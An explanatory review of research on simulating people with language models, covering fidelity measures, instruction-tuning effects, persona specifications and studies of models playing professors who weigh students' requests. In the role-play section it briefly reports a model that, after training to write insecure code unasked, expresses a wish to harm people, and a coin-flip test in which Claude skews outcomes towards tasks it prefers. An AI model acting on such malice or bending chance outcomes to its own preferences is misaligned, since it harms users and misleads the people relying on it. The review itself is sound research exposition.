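# Simulating people with language models in social and academic exchanges: fidelity, stereotyping and limits

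## What a language model does when it plays a person

Persona simulation means instructing a language model to write or decide as another person would. That person, the persona, can be a type (such as "a professor"), an invented individual, or a real one. For example, *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) had a model act as Dr. Sofia Martinez, a fictional, newly appointed assistant professor. The model was given her background, followed by an email from a master's student who hoped to do a PhD with her.

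Any current chat assistant will produce a courteous, well-organised reply to such an email, but it is harder to know what that reply is evidence of. A real assistant professor in her first year might have money for one student or for none, and she might answer in two lines or forget to answer. A simulation's target is the person or group whose behaviour it should match, and its fidelity is how closely it matches the target on some stated measure, such as opinions, knowledge, style or decisions. A builder also has to consider competence expression, which is how far the reply shows the knowledge and record that a professor's job implies.

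People build these simulations for several purposes. A new supervisor can rehearse an awkward conversation with a simulated student. Social scientists run surveys and experiments on simulated respondents, partly because they are cheaper. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, puts the cost of human participants at $18 to $61 an hour and of simulated ones at about two cents. Software developers test products on simulated customers. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) compared how well a home assistant satisfied personas who put comfort first and personas who wanted their devices to run for less time. Other simulations answer on a real person's behalf. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AI YOU Town*, imagine a town of digital twins, each built from data about one real person, where a twin might befriend other users or work as a school counsellor. The consequences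 of a poor simulation depend on its use. Rehearsing with an unrealistically kind simulated professor wastes an afternoon, but a twin that offers someone a PhD place has made a promise in a real person's name.

### Continuing a text

A language model assigns a probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, contains a description of Dr. Martinez and the student's email. The same procedure continues that text to produce her reply.

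The procedure can produce a character because knowing who is writing makes the next word much easier to predict. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story that a model completed. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he writes a lukewarm reference. A plausible ending depends on what David wants and what Linda does not know.

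Kang puts the idea as a formula. Let c be the text so far, u the next utterance, and z everything hidden about the writer, such as identity, beliefs and aims. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

If the context c holds only the student's email, the writer z could be anyone who might plausibly answer it, including administrators and other students. Adding the words "newly appointed assistant professor" shifts p(z | c) towards writers who fit that description, and the likely replies change accordingly. Kang uses this to describe the model's behaviour and does not claim that the model computes the integral.

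In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a persona changes a model's answers. They asked a model the same two-option question twice, changing one attribute of the persona in between, such as its stated tolerance for risk, and recorded how far the log odds of the first option moved. They did this for 57 attributes in seven families of small open models, before and after the developers' later rounds of training. The later training usually made personas matter more, but unevenly. In one model, OLMo-3, it strengthened the persona's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. The more responsive version of a model sometimes matched human survey data less well. Recalibrating its confidence removed most of this loss of fit, but left errors in how the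 model ranked groups relative to one another.

A description also changes what human readers conclude. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a model side by side and then pick the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told only to seem human, people picked it 36% of the time. When it was also given the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang, they picked it over the real person 73% of the time. This result measures believability rather than fidelity, because the persona didn't describe any particular person. A fluent, believable email from Dr. Martinez is likewise not yet evidence of fidelity to any professor.

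### The assistant underneath

A base model is a language model that has had only its first training, on a huge body of mostly human text. Common chat assistants are instruction-tuned models. Their developers train a base model further, first on example answers and then by rewarding replies that people or other models rate highly, until it reliably follows requests and helps. The professor is therefore a second role for a model that already plays a helpful assistant by default.

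In an example from Kang, models played a traveller with a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID. The other party opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" A human traveller and a base model each replied that they were fine. An instruction-tuned model replied that it was good, was in town for the day and wanted recommendations, and that COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating would be best. Over whole conversations, tuned models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per utterance by an automatic count, compared with 0.9 for people and about the same for base models. Part of that gap is an artefact, because tuned models tend to repeat the wording of their instructions, which makes their preferences easier to count.

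The dissertation also measures perplexity, which does not depend on counting preferences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so a low value means that the model assigns the text high probability. For real human replies on Reddit, Kang's figures imply a perplexity of about 13 for the base version of Qwen3-14B and about 86 for the tuned version, so tuning moved that model a long way from how people write. For Mistral-Small-24B, perplexity rose only from about 11 to 13, which suggests that the damage depends heavily on how a developer does the tuning.

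*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in conversations with customer-service software. The simulated customers wrote too much, stayed polite throughout, volunteered everything the software needed and put up with its mistakes. The software succeeded 63.6% of the time with humans and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap between simulated and real users.

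A language model's broad knowledge can also cause competence leakage, in which the simulation shows knowledge that the person described does not have. For example, a simulated pupil who is supposed to be stuck on fractions may reason like someone who is not. Jones and Bergen found a hint that a lack of knowledge can be revealing. When their judges based a verdict on what a witness did not know, the verdict was more likely than most to be right.

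The assistant's habits are harder to see when a model plays a professor, since professors are also knowledgeable and often helpful. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this overlap inside three open models. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, averaged the internal activity for each role, and extracted the main direction along which the roles differed. Ghosts, bards and hermits lay towards one end, while reviewers, tutors, researchers and consultants lay towards the other, close to the model's default assistant character. Models typically took on such professional roles while still calling themselves AI. When Qwen 3 32B was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that an Alibaba laboratory had developed it. When the researchers pushed its internal activity away from the assistant end, it claimed to be from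 São Paulo. PhD applicants rarely ask such pointed questions about identity, so the experiment shows that the assistant character is still present but is weaker evidence of how much it affects an ordinary email.

Word choice also reveals the underlying model. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran a simulated social network on five different models and tried to identify the model and persona behind each post from its wording alone. They got the model right 92% of the time and the persona 33%. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because guessing would identify the model about a fifth of the time, while 33% is fourteen times chance for the personas. The personas therefore left a clear mark too, although they were profiles of AI agents from a social platform, not of people. Still, someone reading a batch of simulated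 emails will probably find the model's own manner easiest to recognise.

### Role-play and later accounts

Most later accounts start from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). The paper proposes treating a dialogue system as playing a character, so that people can discuss what the character wants without attributing wants to the software. It adds that a language model is closer to an improviser than to an actor who has studied a part in advance, because many characters remain possible at any moment, though fewer as the conversation goes on.

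Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind, but a model can play without choosing one, by giving answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player asks for the object and then regenerates that last reply, a different object may appear. Likewise, unless the prompt mentions Dr. Martinez's research budget, it is undetermined until the student asks, and a second run may give her a grant that she lacked in the first. Writing the budget into the prompt solves this, as does letting the model keep hidden notes, a remedy that Shanahan and colleagues also mention. The improviser picture also explains persona drift, the gradual departure from an assigned persona over a conversation, because each new message becomes part of the text that the model continues. The argument rests on how sampling works and on simple demonstrations.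 It is explicitly about base models, so it leaves open how instruction tuning affects this behavior.

Marks and colleagues argue that a model's initial training teaches it to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of their best evidence comes from odd side effects of training. A model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests starts expressing a wish to harm people. If the training requests ask for insecure code explicitly, this wider malice does not appear. The model learns to write nearly the same code in both cases, but writing it unasked suggests a different sort of character from writing it on request. Evidence from inside the models also supports this account. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are patterns of activity in a network that control character traits, and Marks and colleagues report that prompts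 and training shift the same patterns. Lu and colleagues found their assistant direction in base models too, where it favours helpful human types such as consultants and coaches.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. In one test, they wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide whether the model got a task it liked or a harmful one it disliked, then let the model continue the message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the coin land on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time, while its base model mostly stayed near even odds across variants of the test. One possible explanation is that the network has acquired preferences of its own, separate from any character it plays. Another is that the network itself is neutral but the Assistant's traits affect everything it writes, which the essay calls persona leakage. An intermediate view is that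 a simple mechanism selects which character to present. If leakage is the right explanation, a simulated professor would have some of the Assistant's preferences even when she never breaks character, but the coin-flip test cannot show this.

The account also does not settle whether a tuned model asked to play a professor switches to that character or has the Assistant perform it. Kang holds that the Assistant usually performs it, so a tuned model gives the Assistant's interpretation of how a person ought to behave. Kang proposes returning to base models and steering them with long first-person life stories. Comparisons of base and tuned models mostly favour that view, but they cover only English text and open models of up to 24 billion parameters. In one family, Qwen2.5, the tuned version matched the human mix of conversational moves at least as well as the base version.

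### What counts as a match

Whether any of this undermines a simulation depends on whom or what it is meant to resemble. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) distinguishes resembling a particular person from seeming human in general, and notes that a fictional persona can seem human without resembling any particular person. Lin and colleagues divide personas into demographic types, characters and real individuals, and find a different typical failure in each.

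Suppose that Dr. Martinez stands for new assistant professors in general. No single reply is correct, so the test is whether people who know the job find the reply plausible for a member of that group. The main danger is stereotyping, where the simulation bases behaviour on the group label more than real members of the group would warrant. Detecting this takes many replies, which also reveal persona collapse, where differently described personas respond more alike than real people would. Averages can mislead here because, as *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) points out, errors about individuals can cancel out and leave a group figure that looks right.

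An invented person can be checked only against her written description. A person or a model judge (a language model that scores another model's output) can check whether her field, history and manner stay as written, but passing this check does not make her sound real. *Back in Style* (2026) replaced lists of adjectives with target rates for particular features of style. Most models then produced personas that were easier to tell apart, but after reading the results, the researchers concluded that following the specification was not the same as sounding natural.

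A simulation of a real professor has to match that professor's record. Builders supply the record through retrieval, which finds relevant old emails and adds them to the prompt, or through fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the emails. In one test, *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a person's past messages and a new message to answer, and must pick that person's actual reply from four candidates. In other rounds, it writes a reply, and a model judge compares it with the real one.

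Fidelity also depends on the judge, since a stranger will accept an email that a close colleague would find odd. Brunet scores a simulation by the judge's advantage in telling it from the original, |2 × accuracy − 1|, where zero means that the judge cannot tell them apart. The same formula can be applied to the Turing test above, where the comparison was with people in general. Judges facing GPT-4.5 with its persona identified the human 27% of the time, an advantage of 0.46. Against Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which won 56% of its games with the same persona, the advantage was 0.12. By this measure LLaMa-3.1 was the closer match even though it fooled judges less often, because GPT-4.5 differed from real people in a way that judges usually mistook for being human.

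## Describing the person to the model

There are roughly six ways to tell a model whom to play. In rising order of effort, they are a short label, a list of attributes, a life story or interview, samples of the person's writing, retrieval from an archive, and fine-tuning. Builders often combine them. The first five change only the model's input text, while fine-tuning changes its weights.

### Labels and attribute lists

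A label such as "You are an assistant professor of biology" is short and requires no research, but it brings in whatever the training text associates with such people, including things the builder never intended. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a persona aged 65, which may also activate assumptions about retirement, health and income. A builder who changes only the age may therefore change those assumptions too.

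An attribute list makes more of these things explicit. Researchers usually write it as answered questions ("What is your political affiliation? Republican") or as a short biography in the first or second person. A list takes little work to write if the builder knows the values, and it is the easiest description to check and to vary one item at a time. But it doesn't show how the facts fit together, so the model has to fill in the rest from what is typical.

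Listing a persona's attributes sometimes barely affects the model's answers. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, simulated a survey in which American Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Real partisans rated their own party about 1.6 points higher than their opponents rated it. When the base model Mistral-Small received each persona's attributes, including party, as question-and-answer pairs, the gap was 0.05 for Democrats and 0.12 for Republicans.

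A persona description can also influence the model too strongly. *C MAS Challenge of Realistic Personas in Social Network Simulations* argues that very detailed identities turn simulated users into caricatures who follow polarising instructions rigidly. In its experiment, which removed layers of identity one by one, even minor changes to the persona significantly altered the outcome. A builder therefore can't tell from the length of a list of traits whether it will influence the model too little or too much.

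### Life stories

A life story can convey values and a manner of speaking that nobody would think to list. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) had base models write about 10,000 such stories in answer to an open prompt like "Tell me about yourself". One narrator, in their 60s, remembers going to school hungry while their mother spent the grocery money on roses.

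The stories come first in this method, and the researchers find out afterwards whom each one could represent. They put a demographic questionnaire to each narrator several times, because a story may leave income or education open, and so obtained a probability for every trait. They then scored how well story j suits a real survey respondent i, whose traits are tᵢ₁ … tᵢₖ:

w(i, j) = ∏ₗ P(dⱼₗ = tᵢₗ)

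A story's score for a respondent is the product of the probabilities that its narrator has each of the respondent's traits. In the simpler of two matching schemes, each respondent gets the highest-scoring story, even if another respondent already has it. The model reads that story, with the respondent's demographics appended, and answers the survey.

Moon and colleagues tested matched life stories on three national surveys by the Pew Research Center. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how much of the simulated answer distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the human one. With Llama-3-70B, matched stories came closest in all three surveys. In the first, the distance was 0.227, against 0.238 for answered questions and 0.254 for a short biography. Randomly assigned stories gave a distance of 0.270, so a life story that doesn't fit the person can be less accurate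 than a short description. Most of the error remained even with matched stories, since two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.057. With Mixtral-8x22B, the short biography beat the matched stories in two of the three surveys.

Kang and colleagues lengthened the stories by turning them into interviews. A base model answered a series of questions from an oral-history project, reading its earlier answers each time. A second, instruction-tuned model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or contained junk such as computer code. With these interviews, Mistral-Small's partisan gap rose to 1.02 for Democrats and 1.07 for Republicans. Stories from ten questions, averaging 2,107 words, fitted the human answers better than 598-word stories from one question. The consistency check alone cut the Wasserstein distance by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones.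 The last two comparisons come from one model and one survey, but the effect of contradictions is large enough to justify proofreading any long description. With two Qwen models, however, the shorter stories from Moon and colleagues' method matched Republicans' ratings of the parties better.

The choice of model also matters here. Kang and colleagues gave life stories to GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, using a procedure in which simulated experts first summarised each story. The partisan gap was close to the human figure, at 1.26 and 1.49. However, the gap relative to the spread of individual answers was 3.6 for Democrats, compared with 2.2 among real people, because GPT-4o's partisans agreed with one another too much. Both the procedure and the model differed, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible. Moon and colleagues call instruction-tuned models "completely unsuitable"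 for writing these life stories because the stories they produce are short, vague and evasive.

The method's main drawbacks are that it requires access to a base model, someone has to generate and check the stories, and every question needs a long prompt. *Anamnesis* (2026) reduces the work with an open platform that stores stories, matches them to a population and runs the survey. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) builds its personas with the same interview method, and Kang reports that such personas reproduce people's favouritism towards their own party in games of sharing and trust. This evidence concerns groups, and a story matched to a respondent still describes someone else, so a digital twin needs an interview with the real person. Moon and colleagues consider such interviews promising but expensive and hard to share without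 breaching privacy.

### Detail that a model invents

Most builders would take the shortcut of asking a chat assistant to turn "assistant professor, 34, biology" into a page of vivid biography. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what this does to a simulated population. They had six models produce about a million personas at four levels of invention. The first level contained only demographic facts based on census data. At the second, a model added further factual attributes, and at the third it added attitudes and tastes. At the fourth, it wrote a free description of the person.

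The personas then voted in simulated US presidential elections and answered about 500 survey questions. The more a model had invented, the further the election results moved towards the Democrats, ending in a Democratic sweep. The invented descriptions were also too positive. One model, Yi-34B, was an exception, so the size and direction of the skew depend on the model. *Digital Twins* (2025), a summary of this research by Columbia University's DAPLab, calls the effect a "blue-shift".

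A little notation shows why extra detail can make a simulation worse. Suppose a builder knows only a person's demographics, d, and a model invents further details, z. The simulated answers u then follow

p(u | d) = ∫ p(u | d, z) q(z | d) dz,

where q is the model's habit of inventing. Nothing in z came from the person, so z can't reveal anything about her that d did not. If q matched the way real lives vary among people with those demographics, the invention would at least restore some variety. If q favours cheerful, public-spirited people, every persona leans the same way, and a larger sample does not cancel the error. Detail from the person is different because it can contradict what the model expects. A biologist who takes no students before her tenure decision is a useful fact about that biologist because a model would be unlikely to guess it.

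The life stories in the previous section are also invented, but they often helped, most likely because they were written by base models, which produce less cheerful text than assistant models. Whether a story is written to fit given demographics may matter less. Moon and colleagues also tried such stories, and by Wasserstein distance these did worse than the matched stories with Llama but better with Mixtral in all three surveys.

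Real data about people helps only if it is relevant to the question. When Zhang and Ma built twins from survey answers, the answers most relevant to personality predicted a person's personality scores nearly as well as the full profile did, and better than demographics alone. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) used eight sources of behavioural data to build personas for five surveys. Personas built from data in an unrelated domain rarely beat a single demographic attribute, partly because the models had inferred people's demographics wrongly. Supplying the true demographics improved the results substantially.

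### Writing samples, archives and fine-tuning

A few of a person's own messages, pasted into the prompt, show length, greetings and bluntness better than adjectives can. They take up some space and, for a real person, require permission. Facts about the person are a poor substitute. Zhang and Ma found that richer profiles brought the content of free-text answers closer to people's own but left differences in individual language. But a few samples can't show how the person would decide a new kind of case, and a model given only refusals may learn to refuse.

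Academics leave an unusually large body of public writing. *The Relic Condition* (2026) argues that a scholar's publications reveal how they define their subject, what evidence they admit and which arguments they reject. *DeepConnect* (2026) uses such material to let researchers rehearse first contact with a possible collaborator. It gives GPT-5.1 the collaborator's name and fields and the abstracts of all their publications, and tells it to stay within that record and acknowledge when a topic falls outside it. This approach suits questions about research, but abstracts don't reveal whether the person has money for a student or is too busy to reply.

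Retrieval becomes useful when the archive is too long for the prompt. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes a system that splits a scientist's papers into passages and indexes them by meaning and by exact words. The system also summarises how the scientist's interests changed over time and builds a map of their main concepts, with notes on their reasoning and style. For each question, it loads the map and notes, finds the relevant period, uses it to refine the search, and passes the best passages to the model. The builder can add new papers without retraining the model but has to maintain the index. The system also can't retrieve anything that was never written down.

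The paper's benchmark, Sci-Twin, covers 200 randomly chosen scientists with 30 to 60 publications each. Eight questions per scientist are about whether they have worked on a given concept, with related concepts as decoys. Another eight involve picking the scientist's next paper from ten candidates, given their recent papers. A model rewrote the candidates as summaries, which removed the scientist's own wording. A separate test, with 151 questions on 20 researchers, involves picking the keywords of a researcher's next paper from ten sets, given one paper. The decoys come mainly from the same journal or conference and from works that the given paper cites.

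| Correct answers | Qwen3-14B, no memory | Qwen3-14B, MirrorMind | GPT-4o-mini, no memory | GPT-4o-mini, MirrorMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the scientist worked on this concept? | 62.4% | 72.0% | 59.4% | 68.7% |
| Which of ten papers came next? | 37.4% | 49.3% | 42.1% | 52.4% |
| Which of ten keyword sets came next? | 49.0% | 53.0% | 52.3% | 55.0% |

*MirrorMind* treats the next-paper task as a test of how a scientist thinks. The scores are good evidence that the system captures a research topic but weak evidence that it captures judgement, partly because a scientist's next paper also depends on grants, students and collaborators. Guessing would score 10%, and most of the improvement over guessing came without any memory of the person, because the recent papers in the question already reveal the topic. Memory added 10 to 12 points. On the keyword test it added three or four points,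 which is only four to six more correct answers out of 151, although the right answer entered the model's top three noticeably more often.

*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more cleanly. Its benchmark covers 217 AI researchers and holds back each one's most recent topic. A model has to reason through a problem from that topic as the researcher would, and a model judge scores the result from 1 to 5 on five kinds of consistency, such as how the researcher frames problems and which approaches they avoid. Averaged over the five, Llama-3.1 scored 3.09 with no history, 3.12 with the researcher's papers on other topics, and 3.58 with their papers on the same topic. Qwen-3 scored 3.52, 3.56 and 4.03. Another person's papers lowered the scores. The researcher's papers on other topics, which could convey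 only their way of thinking, added almost nothing. The largest gain from these papers was 0.1 to 0.2 points, in avoiding approaches the researcher had criticised, so some of the researcher's judgement may carry over.

Fine-tuning trains the model on examples from the archive, such as emails that a professor received paired with her replies. The prompt then doesn't need to describe her habits. According to Lin and colleagues, fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power, transfers poorly to other personas and may damage the model's general abilities. Facts that change often, such as whether she has a vacancy, are better kept in the prompt, where correcting them takes seconds.

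### A specification for an assistant professor

An invented professor has no archive, so the builder has to supply whatever a decision depends on. The specification below describes one such professor, Dr. Karin Holm, who receives emails from prospective PhD students. The right-hand column names the failure each line is meant to prevent.

| Part | Text given to the model | Failure it guards against |
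|---|---|---|
| Facts and record | You are Dr. Karin Holm, a second-year assistant professor of civil engineering at a mid-sized public university. You study flooding in cities. You have eleven papers, one three-year grant and one PhD student. You have never seen a student through to graduation. | An inflated record, or a grant that appears in one run and vanishes in the next |
| Limits of knowledge | You know drainage models well. Collaborators handle any machine learning, and you can't judge a new method yourself. You don't know the visa rules or next year's stipend. | Competence leakage |
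| Goals | You need two papers out before your review in March. You want a student who can run field sensors, and would rather wait a year than take the wrong person. | Helping the student as if that were her only aim |
| Current workload | You are teaching a new course to 140 students and owe a grant report on Friday. You answer this kind of email in batches, on your phone. | Long, thorough replies |
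| Relation to the correspondent | You have never met the student. You get several such emails a week. | Unearned warmth and praise |
| Grounds for saying no | You can fund one student, from September. You turn down anyone who can't program or must start sooner. You never promise a place, because a committee decides. | Agreeing to everything, or making promises |
| Writing sample 1 | "Hi Tomas, your thesis is close to what we do. Can't say anything on funding till the end of the month. Could you send me the code from chapter 3? Karin" | The assistant's polished style |
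| Writing sample 2 | "Dear Mr Iqbal, I'm not taking anyone this year, sorry. The hydraulics group is bigger and might be. Good luck with it. K. Holm" | Learning her style from a yes alone, and so softening every no |

Negative statements are easy to leave out, because people tend to describe others by what they know and do. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) has a model write profiles of researchers from their papers and encourages it to include what each researcher does not know, do or prefer. It also instructs the model to say how the researcher differs from most others in the field. By that standard, a profile would include "never seen a student through to graduation" but leave out "passionate about research".

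A description this detailed may lead the model to volunteer private facts. The instruction-tuned model that played Kang's traveller recited the traveller's private wishes in its first reply, and the simulated Dr. Holm may likewise tell a stranger about her March review. Adding a line that tells the model to mention these facts only if the email calls for them should help, though the model can ignore it.

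The builder should write or check every line that affects a decision, even if a model drafts the rest, and then test those lines by deleting them one at a time. If the builder deletes Dr. Holm's reasons for saying no and she still turns away a student who needs to start in January, something else in the description is causing the refusal.

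## Putting the model in a professor's place

Once a description like Dr. Holm's is in the prompt, the model has to act on it. Only two studies seem to have directly tested models as professors dealing with students or strangers who want something from them. In one, the models explained how they would win an applicant's trust, and in the other they decided who should receive a paper, a dataset or a CV. Researchers have also emailed similar requests to thousands of real academics, so the simulated decisions can be compared with real ones.

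### Winning an applicant's trust

Dr. Martinez comes from *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, a pilot study that applies a theory by the trust researchers Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. In this theory, trust is the belief that someone you rely on to help with a goal can and will do their part. The study uses three components of trust: willingness, the belief that the other person is inclined to act in your interest; competence, the belief that they can do the task well; and safety, the belief that they won't harm you, so you can lower your guard. A student looking for a supervisor has to believe that the professor wants to supervise her, can do it well, and won't make her regret admitting a mistake.

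The researchers first used GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Gemma 2 as observers. They gave the models the theory and then five dialogues between Daniel Hayes, a well-known AI professor, and Alex Johns, a recent graduate who wants to do a PhD with him. In the first, Hayes questions Alex's idea for applying machine learning to healthcare and asks for a more careful proposal. Alex brings a better one to their second meeting. Hayes then sets him a three-week task and tells him to email if he gets stuck. By the fourth dialogue, Alex has missed a second deadline without asking for help, and Hayes simplifies the task and demands weekly updates. In the fifth, Alex gives up the PhD for a job in industry.

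After each dialogue, the model stated each person's goal, judged the trust on both sides and suggested how to improve it. It then summarized its answer, and the researchers put the summary into the next prompt with the new dialogue. This keeps the prompt short, but any mistake in the summary is carried into the next prompt. GPT-4o made such a mistake after the first dialogue, when it listed a clear methodological approach among the things Hayes had asked for, although by the researchers' reading he had not mentioned it.

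Anushka Debnath, the first author, wrote reference answers, and the researchers scored the models against them from 0 (entirely wrong) to 3 (a complete match). They report scores for the first and fourth dialogues. GPT-4o did best on the first, with full marks on everything except willingness. On the fourth, it scored only 1 for safety; it described a safe setting in which Alex could admit difficulties, while Debnath's answer noted that Alex feared losing his chance of a PhD. Hayes had just warned Alex that he might reconsider whether Alex was suited to this kind of research, so Debnath's reading is more convincing. GPT-4o seems to have taken the supportive parts of the conversation at face value.

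In the second part of the study, the models themselves played the supervisor, Dr. Martinez. Each model first read her background. She works on interpretable AI for medical diagnosis, has published in niche journals and spoken at European conferences, teaches many courses, and has very few PhD students but wants more. Her institute offers applicants templates, funding information and conditional admission. The prompt then described the email from the master's student, Georgia Francis, without quoting it. The models had to explain how they would get Georgia to trust Dr. Martinez and enrol, and what they would do after that.

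GPT-4o proposed replying warmly, pointing out shared interests, describing Dr. Martinez's papers and courses, explaining admissions and funding, and suggesting a video call. Later it would send proposal templates, keep in regular contact, introduce Georgia to current students and start planning research with her. The researchers again scored the answers against Debnath's.

| Match with the reference answer (0–3) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Mixtral | Gemma 2 |
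|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Willingness | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Competence | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Safety | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The scores for goals mean little, since the goal was already in the question. The competence scores look more informative, but they depend on Debnath's answer, which mentioned papers, conferences, experience of mentoring research students, and the institute's smooth admissions process. The background gives Dr. Martinez very few PhD students, so a model that left out her mentoring would have been faithful to it but could still have lost marks. A score of 1 may mean that Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2 understated her record, or only that they left out mentoring and admissions.

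A real Dr. Martinez would probably do less than GPT-4o proposed. She is very busy according to the background, yet the plan commits her to many hours of work for someone who has sent one email. The question was also worded as if she wanted Georgia as a student, so the models had no reason to decline or to ask for evidence of Georgia's work first.

When the models played Georgia, they had to win Dr. Martinez's trust instead. The paper describes an equally sensible answer, in which Georgia would show how her research fits Dr. Martinez's, get references, send documents promptly, report her progress and ask for feedback. The researchers give no scores for this role.

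The study has the limits of a pilot. One person wrote all the reference answers, and experienced supervisors might have written different ones. Each role had only one scenario, and the four models are now old. More importantly, the models only described how they would build trust and did not exchange letters with Georgia. The scores therefore show that the models could describe what a welcoming supervisor does, especially when the prompt included a theory that named the headings to cover. They do not show how a simulated supervisor would behave in correspondence.

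### Choosing between requests

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested models' decisions instead of their plans. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n E2B. In a pilot, each model played a professor and received realistic emails one at a time, each asking for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. The models approved every request, wherever the sender came from.

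Because approval was universal, there were no differences to compare, so the researchers made the model choose between requesters. The new prompt began "You are a university professor" and described the professor no further. It then presented two equally polite requesters from different countries and allowed the professor to share with only one. The researchers paired each of 32 countries in the Global North (broadly, the richer industrial countries) with each of 80 in the Global South, for 2,560 pairs. They ran every pair in both orders across three resources, four levels of seniority and five models, a total of 307,200 prompts.

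| Chose the requester from the Global South | North listed first | South listed first | Overall | Estimate at equal national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 92.0% | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 81.0% | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 51.9% | 30.2% | 13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3% | 20.4% | 14.9% | 11% |

The figures for each order are medians over the twelve combinations of resource and seniority, and the overall figures are means. The three large models usually chose the requester from the Global South, and the two small ones usually chose the requester from the Global North.

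The last column comes from an analysis of national income. For each model, AlDahoul and colleagues fitted the equation

ln(P / (1 − P)) = γ₀ + γ₁ log₁₀ GDPₛ + γ₂ log₁₀ GDPₙ + γ₃ Order

Here P is the probability of choosing the requester from the Global South, GDPₛ and GDPₙ are the incomes per person of the southern and northern countries, and Order records which requester came first. For the large models, γ₁ was between −2.19 and −2.34. If the southern country were ten times richer, the odds of choosing its requester would be nine or ten times lower, so an 80% chance would drop to about 30%. A second version of the equation replaced the two incomes with the gap between them, which gave an estimate for countries of equal income.

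Between equally rich countries, Claude showed no clear preference, Gemini leaned slightly towards the Global South and GPT-4o leaned towards the North. The large models' apparent preference for the South was therefore mostly a preference for poorer countries. They chose requesters from Rwanda, Uganda and Ethiopia almost every time and seldom chose those from Qatar or Saudi Arabia, which the study also counts as part of the Global South. Income had little effect on the small models, which favoured the North even when incomes were equal.

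A country's name alone can mislead a model. Georgia is also a US state, and Claude pointed out the ambiguity in 39% of its explanations for pairs that included Georgia. Gemma justified choosing Georgia by its closeness to the university in 40% of cases, so it probably often assumed the requester was American.

The order in which the requesters were listed strongly affected some models' choices. Llama chose the first requester in 95% of prompts when that person was northern and in 55% when that person was southern. The two figures would have been the same if only position mattered, so Llama preferred northern requesters as well as whoever was listed first. Someone who tested only one order could have concluded that Llama almost never helps the Global South or that it is even-handed, depending on the order. Averaged over all models, listing the southern requester first multiplied the odds of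 choosing that person by 4.5.

In a second experiment, the models chose among four requesters from the same country: an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions, and Gemini did so more than 93% of the time for every resource. Claude usually chose the PhD candidate for papers and datasets, but gave the CV to the tenured professor 73% of the time. Llama favoured the PhD candidate strongly for papers (99%) and weakly for CVs (40%).

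The prompt's wording may have exaggerated the preference for PhD candidates. It described them as "conducting dissertation research" but gave no purpose for the postdoctoral researcher or the professor, and the models cited the dissertation in 89% of their reasons for choosing the candidate. The order of the options also affected these results. Models chose an undergraduate 355 times, and the undergraduate was listed first in 353 of those cases. Under one of the five orderings, Gemma chose option B every time.

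Claude selected neither person in 3.3% of its responses, typically explaining that choosing by nationality alone would be discrimination. It still made such a choice in nearly all the other prompts, and it refused more often when the northern requester came first (5.7%) than when the southern one did (1.0%). The models' explanations for their choices are weak evidence of how they made them, because the required format put the decision before the analysis.

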